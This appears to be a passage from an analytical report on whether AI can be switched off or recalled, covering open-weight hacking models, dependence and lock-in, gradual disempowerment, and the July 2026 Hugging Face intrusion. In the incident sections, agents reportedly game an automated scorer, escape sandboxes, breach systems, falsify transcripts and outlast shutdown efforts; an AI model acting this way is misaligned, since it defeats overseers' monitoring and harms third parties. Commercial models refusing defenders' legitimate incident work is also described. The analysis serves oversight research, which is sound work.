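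The $20 comparison leaves out the provider's ability to notice and ban an attacker, although KIberblick acknowledges that nobody can block a privately run model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects this privacy to matter most to organised criminals, who could manage teams of agents to break into a network, keep access and spread to other machines. Lambert's evidence counts against an immediate and obvious wave of attacks, but less against slower or hidden harm, because an attacker using a private copy leaves no record with an AI company.

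Open models also offer privacy and independence from a provider. A hospital could run one without sending patients' data to anyone, and researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires. Open models also help defenders whom commercial services turn away. KIberblick mentions a commercial model that refused to help the maintainer of an open-source program analyse a flaw in it.

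The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 break-in. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The disagreement is partly about which defenders to consider, since Hugging Face had the staff and computers to use an open model during an emergency and few hospitals do.

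The strongest reply to low estimates of marginal risk is that nobody can undo an open release if the estimate was wrong. Suppose a model will be useful for 24 months, bringing 2 units of benefit a month under closed access and 3 under open release. If the model turns out to be dangerous, it also does 10 units of harm a month in both cases, but the developer of a closed model withdraws it after the first month. If the chance of danger is 10 per cent, the expected value is 48 units for open release and about 42 for closed access. At 20 per cent, it is 24 for open release and about 37 for closed access. The two are equal at about 13 per cent. Irreversibility therefore raises the standard of evidence an open release should meet, without making every such release a mistake.

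The risk added by releasing a model also depends on what is already available. Once GLM-5.3 was public, publishing a second model with the same abilities would have added little risk. But if each developer compares its model only with the latest open one, a series of releases that each seem to add little danger can add up to a large increase. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open model for hacking as of June. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 was available too.

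### Staged access

A developer can give selected users access to a model first and add others later, instead of keeping the model secret or publishing it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose participants found more than 10,000 flaws, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could still withdraw access.

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

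According to KIberblick, outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved, but Anthropic got past the safeguards a month later, which suggests that the safeguards did not become very strong. Some could not be enforced once the weights were public anyway. Baptista and Chen describe systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and someone running a private copy can leave these out.

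Staged access also lets one company decide who gets advanced defensive tools. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have these tools too, instead of depending on a few closed-model companies. Anthropic could partly meet this objection by admitting more of these developers and teams, since it can give them access without sharing the weights.

Anthropic could not control how long defenders' head start would last. By Anthropic's tests, Z.ai matched Mythos Preview in less than five months, though a model that far ahead of the trend should take competitors longer. Restrictions at one company protect defenders only until another company publishes the weights of a comparable model.

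## Dependence that makes switching off too costly

A company that keeps a model's weights private can still withdraw the model, but it may not be willing to. The hospital in the opening section had a working off switch, but using it would have endangered patients. People cross this kind of threshold when doing without the AI would be worse for them than living with its faults. This can happen without the AI escaping or being hostile.

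### How the cost of going back rises

An organisation might first give AI a small task that its staff could take back the next day. If that goes well, the organisation hands over more work and stops training people to do it. Experienced staff leave, and the old forms and software fall out of use. Other organisations then adapt to the new arrangement. A hospital's supplier, for example, might close the telephone line that nurses once used for orders. To go back, the hospital would have to rebuild its old system and persuade its suppliers to work with it again.

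Suppose an operator finds a fault that it expects to cost $50 million if the AI keeps running. Returning to manual work would cost $10 million in the first year of use and $200 million in the sixth, a rise of about 82 per cent a year if the rate is constant.

| Year of use | Cost of returning to manual work | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | Switch off |
| 2 | $18 million | Switch off |
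| 3 | $33 million | Switch off |
| 4 | $60 million | Keep running |
| 5 | $110 million | Keep running |
| 6 | $200 million | Keep running |

The threshold lies between the third and fourth years, although neither the AI nor the fault has changed. With a worse fault, the threshold would come later. If the operator expected the fault to cause $250 million in losses, switching off would still be worthwhile in the sixth year.

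Dependence also means people need more evidence of danger before switching off. The $50 million might represent a 5 per cent chance of a $1 billion disaster. In the first year, switching off makes sense if the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent, but by the sixth year only if it is above 20 per cent. If outsiders would suffer most of the harm, an operator that counts only its own losses will stop considering a switch-off even earlier.

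### Collingridge's dilemma and Arthur's lock-in

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change or stop it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, industry and daily life have adapted to the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. In the first year of the example, the operator probably cannot tell a 1 per cent chance of disaster from no chance at all. In the sixth year, it might know that the chance is 10 per cent and still find it cheaper to carry on.

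Collingridge advised people who cannot foresee a technology's harms to keep control of it by choosing options that they can easily correct later.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, a 1989 article by the economist W. Brian Arthur, shows how a technology can become entrenched through increasing returns, meaning it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In the article's model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Suppose half of them value technology A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer B choose A, so A's lead can only grow. Because buyers arrive in random order, one technology eventually gains such a lead by chance, and it may not be the better one.

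Reversing A's lead becomes more expensive with time. When A is 100 buyers ahead, a government would have to pay at least 8 to get a newcomer who naturally prefers B to choose it. When A is 1,000 buyers ahead, the minimum payment rises to 98.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) applies this reasoning to the division of work between people and AI. In the paper's model, tasks go to whichever worker has the best combination of quality, cost and fit with existing procedures, and fit improves with use. An AI system with a small but lasting advantage therefore gets a growing share of the tasks. The paper includes no data on how quickly this happens.

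To keep people in charge, they would bar AI from making irreversible decisions, directly controlling critical resources or expanding its own powers without outside approval. They expect competition to erode these limits. The limits would not prevent dependence even if they held. For example, a doctor who approves every prescription an AI proposes can still forget how to prescribe without it.

### Gradual disempowerment

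So far, the people who depend on the AI still have the power to switch it off. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose that power too, without any AI system seizing it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because none of them can function without human work and thought.
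3. If AI takes over that work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Some existing incentives reward harmful outcomes, and AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

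The claim that states look after people partly because they need them has some historical support. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so a state's need for its citizens is not the only thing that keeps it responsive. No state has yet done without human workers, soldiers and officials, so the later steps are much harder to test.

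Kulveit and colleagues also explain why going back could become harder before AI can do the work. People who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to teach them. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may also lose business to faster competitors.

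Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments tried to protect people from these pressures, they could move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that worsens the problem but omits feedback that would slow it. Threatened workers have often organised, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects AI to spread unevenly because the United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions, which makes it less likely that every country would lose its human skills at once.

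The objection weakens the claim that disempowerment would be worldwide and permanent, though the Luddites' direct effect was short-lived. Jedlička also predicts that people whose jobs depend on AI could form a political bloc to defend it. Dependence would then create opposition to switching AI off, as well as making it more costly to do so.

### A proposed reversibility threshold

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes an explicit threshold for this kind of loss. The scenario is set after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Governments concentrate on visible crises, delegate more decisions to AI and lose the experts who could challenge it. Beyond the "reversibility threshold", governments can no longer rebuild that expertise through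 normal means, because spending the money on AI always looks more worthwhile.

In Sahoo's model, the human capacity to challenge AI shrinks each year by a fraction δ*D* + α. *D* is the share of decisions delegated to AI, δ is the rate of loss from delegation, and α is the rate of loss when people don't use their skills. The central case sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If governments delegate every decision, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year and halves in less than four years. Sahoo's simulation reaches the threshold after 15 to 20 years in the central case, and after 8 to 50 years across the range of rates tested.

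Sahoo regards the result as robust because a threshold appears at every rate tested, but the equation almost guarantees this. Capacity can never rise in it, so continued losses eventually push capacity below any positive level. If government training restored 10 per cent of the original capacity each year, capacity in the central case with full delegation would level off at about 59 per cent of its starting level and never reach a threshold below that.

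Sahoo took the loss rates from older research on subjects such as outsourcing and memory, so they don't measure what AI does to governments either. The sources include *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is an odd basis for estimating how fast unused professional skills fade. A comparison with US budget figures does not involve AI and wrongly treats $150 billion as 86 per cent of federal spending in 2007, when the government spent about $2.7 trillion.

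The years given for the reversibility threshold are therefore part of a scenario, not a forecast. Some of Sahoo's proposed warning signs would be useful to measure, such as how often officials challenge AI recommendations and how long experts stay in their jobs.

### Skill loss among AI users

Direct evidence of skill loss comes from much smaller settings. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It covered only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

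One would expect this if experienced doctors had come to rely on the AI. But the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so something else may have caused the fall. It also did not test whether the doctors would recover their skill with practice, which matters most for a claim of irreversibility.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested what happens when people lose access to AI. Nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey practised mathematics, some with a chatbot based on GPT-4. In a later exam without AI, students who had used an ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without one. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The experiment is good evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, and that the tool's design affects how dependent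 they become.

### When a system fails or its owner withdraws it

In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many organisations that relied on it. Ortutay observes that the breadth of the outages highlighted the world's dependence on a few providers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 per cent of the total. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines still needed repair by hand.

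The CrowdStrike outage shows that suddenly losing a widely used system can do great damage, and that removing the cause does not immediately restore service. It is weak evidence for a point of no return, because about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows software was running again within ten days. The outage was also an accident, whereas people who plan to switch off an AI system can prepare.

The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude is a closer test of how hard it is to stop using an AI system. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift certain limits on military use, the Defense Secretary gave the department and its contractors six months to stop using the company's products. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some staff delayed the work and some officials went back to searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. Palantir, a defence contractor,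 had to rebuild parts of a targeting and intelligence system. The head of another contractor estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer.

The Pentagon nevertheless stopped using Claude by early October, about seven months after the order. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, had reported in September that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work off Claude. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts the delay at more than a month, while 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC, puts it at about two months because so many systems contained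 Claude. The department had meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the case shows that a large organisation can, with considerable difficulty, give up an AI supplier it depends on, but not that it can give up AI.

Emotional attachment can also make people resist the withdrawal of an AI model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025 and brought it back within days, after users protested. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts that took part in the campaign. About 13 per cent described depending on the model for work, and 27 per cent expressed attachment to it as a companion. The sample included only people who posted about the campaign, so it cannot show how common dependence or attachment was among ordinary users.

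OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to newer models. By January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February. Business customers could keep it in customised assistants until April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied 61,846 posts from the campaign and concluded that a newer model does not necessarily replace what users valued in the old one. Similar complaints followed in November (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

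The protests delayed GPT-4o's retirement by six months but did not prevent it. They are evidence that users can make a company delay switching off a model, which could matter if the model were dangerous and time were short. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that the campaign was still going in October, and that one supporter had asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights. If OpenAI had agreed, it could no longer have recalled the model.

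### Keeping a way back

Competing suppliers made it easier to stop using Claude and GPT-4o, because users could move to another model. Switching works if the fault is confined to one company's product. If every leading model had the same fault, or if the supplier of the only safe one could not serve everybody, users would have to go back to having people do the work.

People have also withdrawn technologies that were far more entrenched than today's AI. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. The United States started to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Jedlička recounts that railways in the United States once used more than twenty incompatible track widths before moving to a single standard. In both cases people had a substitute, so they could keep travelling by car and train. Getting rid of leaded petrol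 worldwide also took about half a century, which would be far too slow for withdrawing an AI system that was causing serious harm.

Organisations can keep a substitute for AI ready by continuing to use their old skills and procedures. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, years after dropping the subject, partly because of the risk of attacks on satellite navigation. It could do so because the knowledge had survived elsewhere. An organisation may be unable to do the same once its last experts have died or its records have gone.

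Rehearsals cost money even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the operator in the first example spends $3 million a year on them, or $18 million over six years, and this keeps the cost of returning to manual work at $30 million instead of $200 million. If a fault in the sixth year would cost $50 million, the rehearsals let the operator save $20 million by switching off, so they pay for themselves only if the fault is at least 90 per cent likely. If the fault would cost $500 million, the operator would switch off even without rehearsals, but they would save it $170 million, so they pay for themselves if the fault is at least about 11 per cent likely.

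An operator that expects only small faults may skip rehearsals of working without AI, and competition gives it a further reason to save the money. A regulator could remove the competitive advantage of skipping rehearsals by requiring every competitor to hold them. A hospital that ran one ward without AI for a day each month would also learn how much harder it was becoming to go back to working without it. Its staff would be more willing to use an emergency shutdown system if they already knew how to do so.

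## Detecting and stopping an escape in time

Staff who are ready to switch off an AI system still have to notice in time that something is wrong. An unwanted process keeps growing during the detection delay, the time between its start and its discovery by someone who can stop it. Containment fails if the process grows beyond what responders can remove.

### Growth before anyone notices

A process that doubles every *d* hours and goes unnoticed for *D* hours grows by a factor of 2^(*D*/*d*). A delay of seven days, or 168 hours, has these effects:

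| Doubling time | Doublings in seven days | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 7 | 128-fold |
| 12 hours | 14 | about 16,000-fold |
| 8 hours | 21 | about 2.1 million-fold |

Suppose one escaped copy starts to multiply and responders can remove 200 copies a day. If the copies double daily, they multiply faster than responders can remove them once there are about 290, which takes a little over eight days. If they double every eight hours, this happens at about 96 copies, after 2.2 days.

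A response team ten times as large would extend these deadlines to about 11.5 days and 3.3 days. Earlier detection is often a better use of resources. If the copies double every eight hours, noticing them one day sooner helps as much as making the team eight times as large.

The formula assumes that nothing else slows the growth, but suitable computers would probably run out well before there were two million copies.

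### The attack on Hugging Face

The main real case is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

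More than 50 agents found the shared message board within a few hours of its first message. If that took six hours, their number doubled about once an hour. Growth then slowed to roughly one doubling a day, and the group took about five days to go from 50 to 1,200 agents. At the earlier rate, every agent in the test would have joined within a day. The agents were not copying themselves, so the group could grow only as other agents in the test found the board.

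OpenAI has published a detailed chronology, which includes several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training | An OpenAI team noticed at around this time |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert and decided not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared service they had taken over | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
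| 8 July | Regained internet access | OpenAI did not discover this until later |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. SecurityBrief US published an early account that OpenAI's security team had noticed it first, but OpenAI's later chronology contradicts this. OpenAI staff had seen the agents misbehave before the attack, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

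On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered its own role in the intrusion. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials OpenAI had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

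OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and eight days after they broke into Hugging Face. Once they could run their own commands there, the agents had taken less than 13 hours to gain high-level access to several groups of servers.

The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI began stopping the tests. Activity had fallen after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why they ended. SC Media UK notes that a run could end because the agent had submitted an answer, used up its budget or failed in some other way. If the agents used up their budgets, that ordinary limit did more to stop them than OpenAI's alarms did.

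Hugging Face also removed the intruders from its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the attack and analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It had to switch to an open model on its own computers. A defender who does not have such a model ready could lose time.

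### What the companies recovered

Containment failed, but the companies could reverse most of the damage. Hugging Face fixed the flaw that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding its compromised systems.

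The companies could not fully undo the loss of private information. The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and placed some private data in public ones. Deleting the public data does not remove any copies other people may have made.

Stopping the agents also did not immediately remove the keys and code they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found these and used them to regain administrator access. An escape can therefore resume after the original agents have stopped, even if none of them has copied itself.

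Recalling the main model took longer than OpenAI first thought. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of models had been shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Although OpenAI owned the model and controlled the computers, it took nine days after discovering its role to find this last version.

### A warning shot or negligence?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, told Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that if a company could not contain a model of this ability, people should worry about much more powerful ones.

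Others blame the test, in which OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the software firm Semgrep, told SC Media UK that it was like sending a self-driving race car downhill without brakes, and that "you don't blame the car when it crashes." Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that software sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was not truly sealed, because the agents could reach a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect their critical systems from the internet. An OpenAI employee also told Booth that the company did not monitor models in such tests by default.

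OpenAI's own analysis partly supports the charge of negligence. The company believes the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

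Negligence explains the long delay better than it explains the speed of the attack. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told SC Media UK that human attackers use the same methods every day, but that the agents' speed and coordination were new. So both readings can be true. Better engineering could have prevented this attack, but as agents get faster, the same mistakes leave people less time to respond.

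These interpretations suggest different remedies. Those who blame negligence would strengthen the barriers and monitoring. But Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She wants developers to train models that are not motivated to cheat. OpenAI's next escape was an early test of the repairs.

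### OpenAI's pause and halt system

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and introduced a deadline for responding to alarms. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the training run or test unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the staff on call had let the test continue.

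These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the security upgrades made after the July attack had proved insufficient.

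The alarm worked, and detection was far quicker than in July, but the episode was not stopped quickly. It lasted up to 2 hours and 48 minutes in total. A process that doubled every hour would have grown about sevenfold in that time.

OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models. TechSpot reported that work would resume once the company had validated its fixes and run more test attacks on its own defences. In November, OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now takes place without live internet access and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

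The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. If the alert and acknowledgement took as long as they did in September, a process doubling every hour would still grow by about 24 per cent before it stopped, with less than 1 percentage point of that coming from the 35 seconds. If nobody noticed for a week, the 35-second halt would make almost no difference to the total growth.

*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's abilities. The 15-minute alert in September is evidence of progress, but it is only one case. An OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and the authorities did not hear about it until September. Any average of known delays would also be too low if some escapes remain undiscovered.

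Agents could make detection harder by tampering with the records investigators rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July incident had researched how to falsify transcripts of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. OpenAI's monitors also read models' written reasoning, but Fortune notes that this does not always reveal a model's real motives.

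OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found weaknesses including escapes from strengthened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. Engineers can fix these weaknesses, but others may remain. Keeping models offline also protects only the training and testing stages, since many customers want agents that can use the internet.

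### What an off switch needs

The 2026 incidents suggest six conditions that an off switch must meet to work in an emergency:

- **Someone notices the problem.** OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were back on the internet in July.
- **The right people understand it.** An OpenAI team had seen unauthorised communication in May, but its importance was not clear to those handling the July outage.
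- **Someone has the authority and willingness to act.** Staff who fear blame for interrupting expensive work may wait too long, which a rule like OpenAI's August deadline can help prevent.
- **The switch works.** Regular tests might have exposed the fault in September. The switch must also be out of the agents' reach, since by 19 July they controlled part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.
- **It reaches every copy.** This requires an accurate list of what is running and where, and OpenAI's list in July left out at least one version.
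- **People can tolerate the consequences.** Stopping a test mainly delays research, whereas switching off a system that a hospital depends on could endanger patients.

The switch can fail if any one of these conditions is not met. If each condition had a 90 per cent chance of being met, independently of the others, the switch would work only about 53 per cent of the time. Making one condition certain would raise that figure to only about 59 per cent. A company that improves the halt command but neglects the other conditions may therefore gain little.

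Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that American lawmakers were pushing for AI "kill switches" at the time of the September escape. A law that only required companies to have a kill switch would not have solved the problem, because OpenAI already had an automatic shutdown. Companies would also have to show that the switch worked under realistic conditions.

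### Stopping AI across many organisations

One company's off switch cannot stop copies of a model that run elsewhere. If escaped agents have rented servers, cloud companies can close their accounts. If the agents have hijacked machines, the owners or network operators can disconnect those machines. Somebody must first identify the machines, and these organisations must be willing to act, perhaps in several countries at once. A list of large data centres would help if the model needs specialised hardware.

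*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for comprehensive emergency plans. Such plans can shorten the delay between detection and action by settling in advance whom to call, who may order a shutdown and what evidence they need. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated parts of the same incident for days without knowing it. A shared reporting channel might have helped them realize this sooner.

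Knowing who is responsible matters even more between governments. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish where the attack came from, because the answer would shape the international response. A government that mistook rogue agents for a foreign state's hackers might retaliate against that state instead of working with it to shut the agents down.

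If agents had already spread around the world, governments might consider nuclear electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown or specialised AI programs to fight the rogue system, all of which Vermeer found harmful and unreliable. An internet shutdown could also make the response harder, since responders would need communications to coordinate and share findings.

People need strong evidence to justify such costly measures, which also encourages delay. If gathering that evidence took three days and the agents doubled every eight hours, there would be 512 times as many agents by the end, provided they had enough computers. The measures might then no longer work.

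Closing accounts or disconnecting a single data centre is much less disruptive, so people can justify it on weaker evidence. A false alarm also does less damage, because the owner can reconnect the machines. These measures would be most useful while the agents were still on a few known machines.

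## Comparisons with epidemics, invasive species, computer worms, reactors and climate

The problem of removing something faster than it grows is much older than AI. Health officials, weed controllers and network engineers have all faced it, and nuclear reactor operators routinely keep a chain reaction at its threshold. Both people who warn about AI and people who think the warnings are exaggerated often draw comparisons with these fields. Such a comparison helps only if the same mechanism operates in AI.

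### Epidemics: spread before symptoms

In 2003 a new respiratory disease, SARS, spread to several countries and killed at least 800 people. Doctors had no vaccine, but they contained it by isolating people who fell ill and quarantining their contacts. The same methods have never stopped an influenza pandemic.

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, explain the difference with two numbers. *R*₀ is the reproduction number at the start of an outbreak, before anyone intervenes or becomes immune. θ (theta) is the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms, either because they have not fallen ill yet or because they never will. If health workers isolate a fraction ε of cases as soon as symptoms appear, the reproduction number becomes

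*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − ε + εθ)

The term 1 − ε covers people who are never isolated, and εθ covers infections that isolated people passed on before their isolation. If isolation is perfect, the outbreak shrinks only if *R*₀ × θ is below 1, meaning people infect fewer than one other person on average before showing symptoms.

The table applies the formula to values from the paper's ranges. The *R*₀ of pandemic influenza was too uncertain to narrow down, so the influenza row uses the same value as the SARS row.

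| Disease | *R*₀ | θ | *R* with perfect isolation | *R* with 90% isolated | *R* with 75% isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 3 | 11% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Smallpox | 6 | 10% | 0.60 | 1.14 | 1.95 |
| Influenza | 3 | 40% | 1.20 | 1.38 | 1.65 |

SARS and influenza are equally infectious in this table, but isolation alone stops only SARS. SARS patients shed the most virus five to ten days after falling ill, which gave hospitals time to isolate them. However, patients in Hong Kong often took two days or more to reach hospital. Such delays reduce the advantage because infections passed on during that time count towards θ, just as infections before symptoms do.

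For AI agents, θ would be the share of an agent's copying that happens before defenders can detect it. Suppose each copy would make three more if left alone, and makes 40 per cent of those before it can be detected. Even if defenders removed every copy the moment they detected it, each would leave 1.2 successors on average and the population would grow. The replication tests described earlier measured whether agents could copy themselves, but not how much copying they could do undetected. A company could measure this by letting test agents spread inside a sealed network with its usual monitoring switched on.

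The comparison is weaker for concealment. A virus cannot choose to delay symptoms, but an AI agent that knew what triggered the alarms might avoid triggering them until it had copied itself several times. θ could therefore rise in response to monitoring. Computer networks can also record every connection between their machines, which gives defenders an advantage that doctors lack.

"Controllable" is as ambiguous in epidemiology as "containment" is in AI. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues give three possible meanings in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*: eliminating the disease from an area, keeping the reproduction number below 1, or keeping severe cases at a manageable level. COVID-19 is still circulating, partly because many infections come from people without symptoms, but in vaccinated populations it might now count as controlled in the third sense. Stray AI agents that persisted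 but were fairly harmless could be considered controlled in the same sense.

Smallpox shows that people can reverse a hazard even after it has spread around the world. It killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

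Smallpox was unusually well suited to eradication. It infected only humans, most cases had a recognisable rash, and an effective vaccine had existed since 1796. A copy of a model's weights on a disk has no comparable visible sign, and it can still work after years of disuse. Even the smallpox virus has not been completely eliminated, since one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still keep samples.

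### Invasive species: the size of the infestation

Eradicating a weed means removing every plant and living seed from an area the species is unlikely to reach again. The longer the weed has been spreading, the more ground people have to search. Eradication in this sense is close to what recall means for AI.

The best-known figures come from the ecologists Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn, who in 2002 compared attempts to eradicate weeds in California. EPPO's *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* (2007), from the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, gives these success rates for California:

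| Infested area | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 hectare | Almost all |
| 1 to 100 hectares | About 30% |
| 100 to 1,000 hectares | About 25% |

The success rate falls steeply at first and then hardly at all, although the infestations in the last row are many times larger than most of those in the row above. These figures don't suggest a critical size at which eradication suddenly becomes impossible. They may also overstate the success rate for large infestations, because managers are more likely to try to eradicate one if the weed looks easy to remove.

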